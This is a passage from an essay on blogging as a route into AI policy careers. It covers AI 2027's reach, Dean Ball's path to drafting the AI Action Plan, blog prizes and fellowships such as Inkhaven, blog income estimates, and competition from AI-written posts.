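
The few successes they found were closer to investigative journalism. David Roodman showed that the lending website Kiva didn't work the way it implied, the New York Times covered his post, and Kiva changed its site. Justin Wolfers wrote about errors in US census data, and the Census Bureau corrected them after the Wall Street Journal picked up the story. These posts identified a specific mistake that somebody had the power to fix, whereas officials have no such simple way to act on a forecast of superintelligence.

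About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario, though he hadn't listened to Douthat's podcast with Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. There is no public evidence that reading the scenario changed any of his decisions.

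The team also had advantages that a new blogger lacks. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI had already made the news. According to Astral Codex Ten, Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, and Thomas Larsen had led a group that advises policymakers. Alexander hoped his own fame would get people to listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor who discusses a famine with an aid expert.

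Dean Ball influenced policy more directly, by taking a job in which he drafted it. He started his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in January 2024 and joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser on AI in April 2025. There he became the "primary staff drafter" of the government's AI Action Plan, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball*. The podcast host Nathan Labenz, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, called him "living proof" that a talented newcomer can reach the highest levels of influence in as little as a year.

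Ball was new to AI but had policy experience, including ten years at think tanks, as Labenz mentions. Ball had managed a programme on state and local government at the Hoover Institution, and the Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball* lists him as a former research fellow at Mercatus. Someone with the same newsletter but no policy background would have been a much less obvious choice.

Ball's audience was fairly small. In *Take off*, the Hyperdimensional post that announced his White House job, he said he had published 75 essays in 16 months and had just over 7,500 readers. That is tiny for a national publication, but it may be enough if those readers include the people who fill policy jobs.

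In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast recorded on his last day at the White House, Ball recalled hearing that the job would mostly involve leading the drafting of the plan, which he thought he could do. His essays were an excellent signal for such a job, though he didn't say they were the reason for the offer. They probably also helped him do the work. He said that White House staff sometimes have 20 minutes to think through a complicated question, so they need well-developed views before they arrive. Writing an essay nearly every week is a good way to develop them.

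It is harder to say how much of the plan reflected Ball's own ideas, because he stressed that White House staff carry out the president's vision even when they disagree with it. He left after four months, partly because he thought others would be better at implementing the plan and partly because he wanted to be free to try out ideas in public again.

In June 2026 Ball announced that he would join OpenAI to lead a new team working on its policy and internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) quoted the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, praising the time Ball had spent "thinking seriously about the biggest questions" facing AI companies. The newsletter was the most public record of that thinking. But by then Ball had also drafted the national AI plan and knew how the White House worked, which would have made him attractive to OpenAI even if he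 had never written a post.

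## What are a new writer's chances, and what does trying cost?

Kokotajlo, Ball and Branwen are poor guides to a beginner's odds, because few people took an interest in their careers until they had succeeded. Fellowships, residencies and prizes meant to produce new bloggers give a fairer picture. The organisers of a fellowship or residency choose people before anyone knows how they will do, so the list of participants includes those who later give up.

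### The FTX-era prize

The most expensive attempt was the 2022 contest that Alexander remembered as getting "like three extra people". Whitaker offered up to five awards of $100,000 each, and the FTX Future Fund budgeted $900,000 for the project. Alexander told Patel he couldn't recall whether $100,000 was the grand prize or the whole pool. Only blogs less than a year old could win. Whitaker hoped they would bring new people into effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Effective Ideas is announcing a $100,000 blog prize* named Leopold Aschenbrenner as one of the judges, two years before he published *Situational Awareness*.

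The organisers said they expected at least 100 entrants, which would make an entry worth $5,000 on average for what they called a part-time job over a year. At ten hours a week that is less than $10 an hour, and at least 95 of the 100 would get nothing. Some readers objected that this suited people who could already afford to write unpaid. Drew DeVault, a free-software programmer, had tried a much cheaper scheme, offering $20 to anyone who started a blog and another $20 if they wrote three more posts within six months. Several of those blogs were still active two and a half years later.

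It is unclear who won the big prizes or how many were paid. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt that November, before the contest year ended, and the project's website later went offline. The count of three new bloggers is therefore one well-informed reader's impression. If he is right and the whole budget was spent, each new blogger cost $300,000. The project's small grants may have achieved more, since one apparently went to Patel, but he had already been podcasting for over a year.

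Whitaker took the idea from a contest run by Tyler Cowen. Marginal Revolution's *Blog and Substack contest winners* (2020) lists Anton Howes, a historian of invention who had recently published a book, and Works in Progress, a new magazine that Whitaker helped run. Cowen was rewarding people whose projects were already under way, which is a safer use of money but gives little evidence of whether a prize can turn someone into a blogger.

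### The Asterisk fellowship

Asterisk, the magazine Clara Collier edits, instead tried a programme that gave writers editing and deadlines. It was for people who already understood an AI topic but weren't comfortable writing about it in public. Asterisk asked donors for $70,000, with $40,000 for a contractor to help run the programme and $30,000 for stipends.

Asterisk's *AI Blogging Fellowship* advertised 15 places for the late summer of 2025. Fellows would write three posts in six weeks, at about ten hours a week, and could keep their jobs. They would get $1,000, help from editors and a writing coach, and access to mentors including Alexander and Dean Ball. The budget comes to about $4,700 per advertised place, and the schedule allows about 20 hours per post.

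Asterisk's request for money also gives some encouraging evidence about jobs. Several organisations working on AI policy had asked its editors for advice on hiring writers, and the editors usually had nobody to recommend. Austin Chen of Manifund, the site where Asterisk was raising the money, reported the same trouble finding people who could write clearly and understood the projects. But the editors and Chen wanted the fellowship to go ahead, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, and these employers needed people with both skills. The number of fellows who have since taken such jobs, or who still publish, would be far better evidence about careers.

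### Inkhaven

Inkhaven is much more demanding. Residents live for a month at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and have to leave if they miss a daily post. In November 2025, 41 people published 30 posts each. Very few beginners manage that alone, so the threat of expulsion and the company of other writers evidently work. But unlike most people who start a blog, the residents had also applied, travelled and paid to be there.

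Thirty-six of them filled in a feedback form at the end. They rated the format of 30 posts in 30 days 6.4 out of 10 on average, and about as many had lowered their opinion of it as had raised it. Nineteen said the best thing about the month was the writing, and 16 said it was the people. Most reported solid progress in most skills, but less in finding ideas. One explained that they already had plenty of ideas and had come to get them written, which fits Alexander's view that people rarely lack ideas.

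The most common regret about the writing was that daily deadlines left too little time for longer work. One resident got stuck producing a single post of 600 to 1,200 words each day. Another held back most of the posts on delicate subjects because there was no time to write them carefully. A third admitted to publishing a lot of filler. This matters for anyone who wants to make a career out of writing, because "What 2026 Looks Like", "The Scaling Hypothesis" and *Situational Awareness* were all long pieces that nobody could have written in a day. A month of daily posts may still be good training for such work.

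Although most residents published on Substack, the residency raised the number of posts on LessWrong by 57%, from 477 to 749, and the number of words from 1.0 million to 1.46 million. Only 24 people accounted for the increase, including three outsiders who had copied the idea, and LessWrong's own staff wrote about a fifth of the extra words. Over the same period, the median score that readers gave to everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13. Some readers may have run out of time. One said he was relieved when the residency ended, and another had considered unsubscribing from several residents. More bloggers don't automatically bring more readers, so part of what one writer gains is taken from other writers.

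Satisfaction and output don't measure career progress. A resident can enjoy the month, publish 30 posts and be no closer to a job in AI policy. None of these programmes had a control group, so even a list of graduates with good jobs wouldn't show how much the programme had helped.

As with research fellowships, people who narrowly missed a place would make a fair comparison with those who got in. The Roots of Progress Institute (2025), which promotes writing about technological and economic progress, runs the blog-building course that inspired Asterisk's programme. In 2025 the course had over 400 applicants and 51 finalists, of whom it accepted 31. If as large a share of the other 20 finalists as of the 31 accepted are blogging or working as writers in two years, the course probably made little difference.

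### What a blog pays

Alexander has doubts about the money in blogging, but when Kokotajlo suggested that people might write books because they pay better, he called books "the worst possible financial strategy" and said "Substack is where it's at". He and Patel disagreed about how many bloggers ever make much money there.

A rough calculation shows how both could be right. Substack keeps 10% of subscription income and card fees take a little more, so a writer who charges $8 a month receives about $80 a year from each paying reader. Suppose that 3% of readers pay, that one serious blog in ten reaches 1,000 readers, and that audiences above that size follow the power law described earlier, with α equal to 2. The share of blogs with more than x readers then falls as 1/x, so audiences of at least 20,000 are a twentieth as common as audiences of at least 1,000.

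| Readers | Paying readers | Income a year | Share of blogs that get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | $2,400 | 1 in 10 |
| 7,500 | 225 | $18,000 | 1 in 75 |
| 20,000 | 600 | $48,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | $240,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The percentages are invented, and a writer would earn twice as much if twice the share of readers paid. But whatever the exact figures, a few people earn a great deal, as Patel said, while most never approach a salary. A blog with the readership in the second row might cover part of someone's rent, but Ball had about that many readers when he took a White House job drafting national policy.

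A post behind a paywall reaches fewer of the people who might hire its writer, so someone who mainly wants a job should probably make their posts free to read.

### Hours, mistakes and names

The main thing most people give up to blog is time. At the Asterisk fellows' pace of 20 hours a post, a weekly blog is half a full-time job. Someone who wants to do technical research could spend those hours running experiments or fixing public software, which the Anthropic researchers Patel interviewed treated as better evidence for hiring. Someone aiming at policy or forecasting loses less, because writing analysis is much of the job.

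Alexander would reply that time spent blogging isn't wasted. He told Patel that he reads more books and does more research than he would without a blog, because readers reward him with praise and often money. He thinks he makes "a lot more intellectual progress" as a result. This only partly applies to beginners, since the praise and money come later, if at all. Patel's essay on scaling is a more relevant example for them, because having to take a position improved his questions whether or not anyone read the essay.

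Early mistakes also stay online. Several readers of the 2022 prize announcement gave similar reasons why so much thinking in effective altruism never became public. A private opinion can look like an organisation's official view, and strangers, including future employers, may read it without the context. These worries are most serious for people who already work at an AI company or in government. Students have less to lose because nobody will mistake their posts for official policy.

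Alexander has found the risk smaller than people fear. In his advice to Inkhaven residents on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that when he admits an error or says he doesn't understand something, readers praise his honesty "and nothing bad happens". He expects most of his readers who start blogs to find a similar audience. He may be right about the audience, but a hiring manager who searches for an applicant's name and finds one bad post has much less reason to be generous. Alexander hasn't had to rely on his blog when applying for a job.

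A pseudonym protects against some of this. It worked for Branwen, and for years for Alexander, until a New York Times reporter planned to print his real name in 2020 and he took Slate Star Codex down. He told Patel he was a little worried that AI will make it much easier to identify anonymous writers. A pseudonym also weakens a blog as a signal to employers, who can't connect the posts with an applicant unless the applicant tells them. Telling one employer at a time may be the best compromise, but it only works with employers the writer already knows about.

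The most gradual downside is that writers drift towards whatever their audience rewards. Critics of the 2022 prize worried that entrants would write what effective altruist funders wanted to hear. The organisers answered that they had already given grants to people with major criticisms of the movement.

Readers can distort a blog as easily as funders can. On the first day of the first Inkhaven, a resident, Mikhail Samin, published an attack on Lightcone, the organisation whose campus he was about to live on for a month. Alexander thought the criticisms wrong and unfair, but he admired the nerve of the post, and it was the first from Inkhaven that he remembers discussing with several friends. He says a taste for such fights will probably make a blogger's life worse. It could also lose the blogger a job, because AI safety is a small field and a writer's targets may also be the people who hire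 and fund. The field needs criticism, but this risk is a reason to be sure of the facts before publishing it.

A small expert readership avoids several of these problems. Specialists are harder to impress with a quarrel, and the experiment with economists' tweets suggested that their support is worth more than a large following. Long posts also give them something to judge. Patel told Alexander that he had repeatedly met people who seemed insightful on Twitter but turned out to be "absolute idiots", whereas anonymous bloggers usually had more depth than he expected. This is one man's impression, but 3,000 words are plausibly harder to fake than a tweet, or at least were before language models.

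### Competition from AI

In April 2025, Patel brought up a prediction market on when an AI would write a blog post as good as Alexander's. He remembered it giving about a 15% chance by 2027. Alexander had tried the models and said they did a decent job, though he thought they were better at sentences than at planning a whole post. He spends five to ten hours researching his more demanding pieces, while the models of the time could manage tasks of about an hour. He also suspected that their training had pushed them into "corporate speak", which made it hard to tell how well they could imitate him. He guessed they would catch up when AI agents became good in general, which the AI 2027 scenario put in late 2026.

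That date has arrived. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the length of the research no longer protects him. That doesn't show whether they write as well as he does. Unlike a program, an essay can't be tested until it works, and only readers who don't know who wrote each post can judge the contest fairly. Kokotajlo suggested watching first for an easier achievement, AI comments that readers vote to the top of a discussion. Alexander had already seen some AI comments on LessWrong that weren't great, but he wouldn't have picked them out as unusually bad.

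Beginners have more to worry about from AI than Alexander does. In 2025 he already thought a model could write as well as "a smart average person in a lot of ways", and most new bloggers start at that level. He later encouraged Inkhaven residents by telling them they needn't be brilliant, only competent on a subject people care about. But a model can supply competent prose on a popular subject on request. A clear explanation of how language models work might have found readers in 2021, though many of those readers would now ask a chatbot, which can also answer their follow-up questions.

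One test in Alexander's 2026 advice on Astral Codex Ten is to ask what the reader couldn't "trivially regenerate from a prompt". His example is an essay on whether to marry early. He lists some obvious considerations, such as fertility on one side and a better choice of partner on the other, and points out that anyone could think of them in thirty seconds, as he did. He also drafted a list of reasons an essay might still be worth reading, but deleted it when he noticed that it failed the test.

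In the same post he ranks writing by how close the writer is to firsthand experience. Living with a tribe in Southeast Asia and reporting on it is best. Reading an anthropologist's book about the tribe is second best, and reading a blog post about the book is third. He thinks many people now form opinions from tweets about such posts. Bloggers who get their ideas from other blogs end up telling readers what they read last week. He includes himself, since he reviewed *Seeing Like a State* only after it had become a favourite of Silicon Valley bloggers.

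First-hand facts should keep their value, because a model can't repeat what nobody has written down. If someone spends a month watching how a hospital uses AI, their notes will contain information that no prompt can produce. Asterisk's editors wanted this sort of work too. Their list of neglected subjects included how people in different fields use AI, and they had noticed that conversations at AI offices were deeper than anything online. Alexander was one of their mentors, so his opinion and theirs aren't fully independent.

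Original analysis is less secure from AI. Alexander is proud of posts in which he took a subject everyone was arguing about, such as whether COVID lockdowns worked, and was the first blogger to check the evidence properly. Often the answer was in old scientific papers. In 2025 he could say that AI research tools weren't good enough for this, but agents have since become better at finding and comparing papers. The writer's advantage may now lie in choosing the question. Alexander praised an Inkhaven post that asked why historians propose several very precise sets of dates for King Hammurabi's reign when they can't agree on which is right. A chatbot could probably have explained this, but few readers would have thought to ask.

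The evidence for all this is still thin. Alexander and Asterisk were describing what they like to read, and nobody in these programmes measured whether posts with new facts did better. The best support comes from older cases such as David Roodman's post on Kiva, which led the charity to change its website because he had found something specific that others had missed. Now that anyone can produce a fluent essay, employers can learn little about an applicant from fluency. This gives them a new reason to look for original data, interviews and dated predictions that came true, which still show that somebody did the work.
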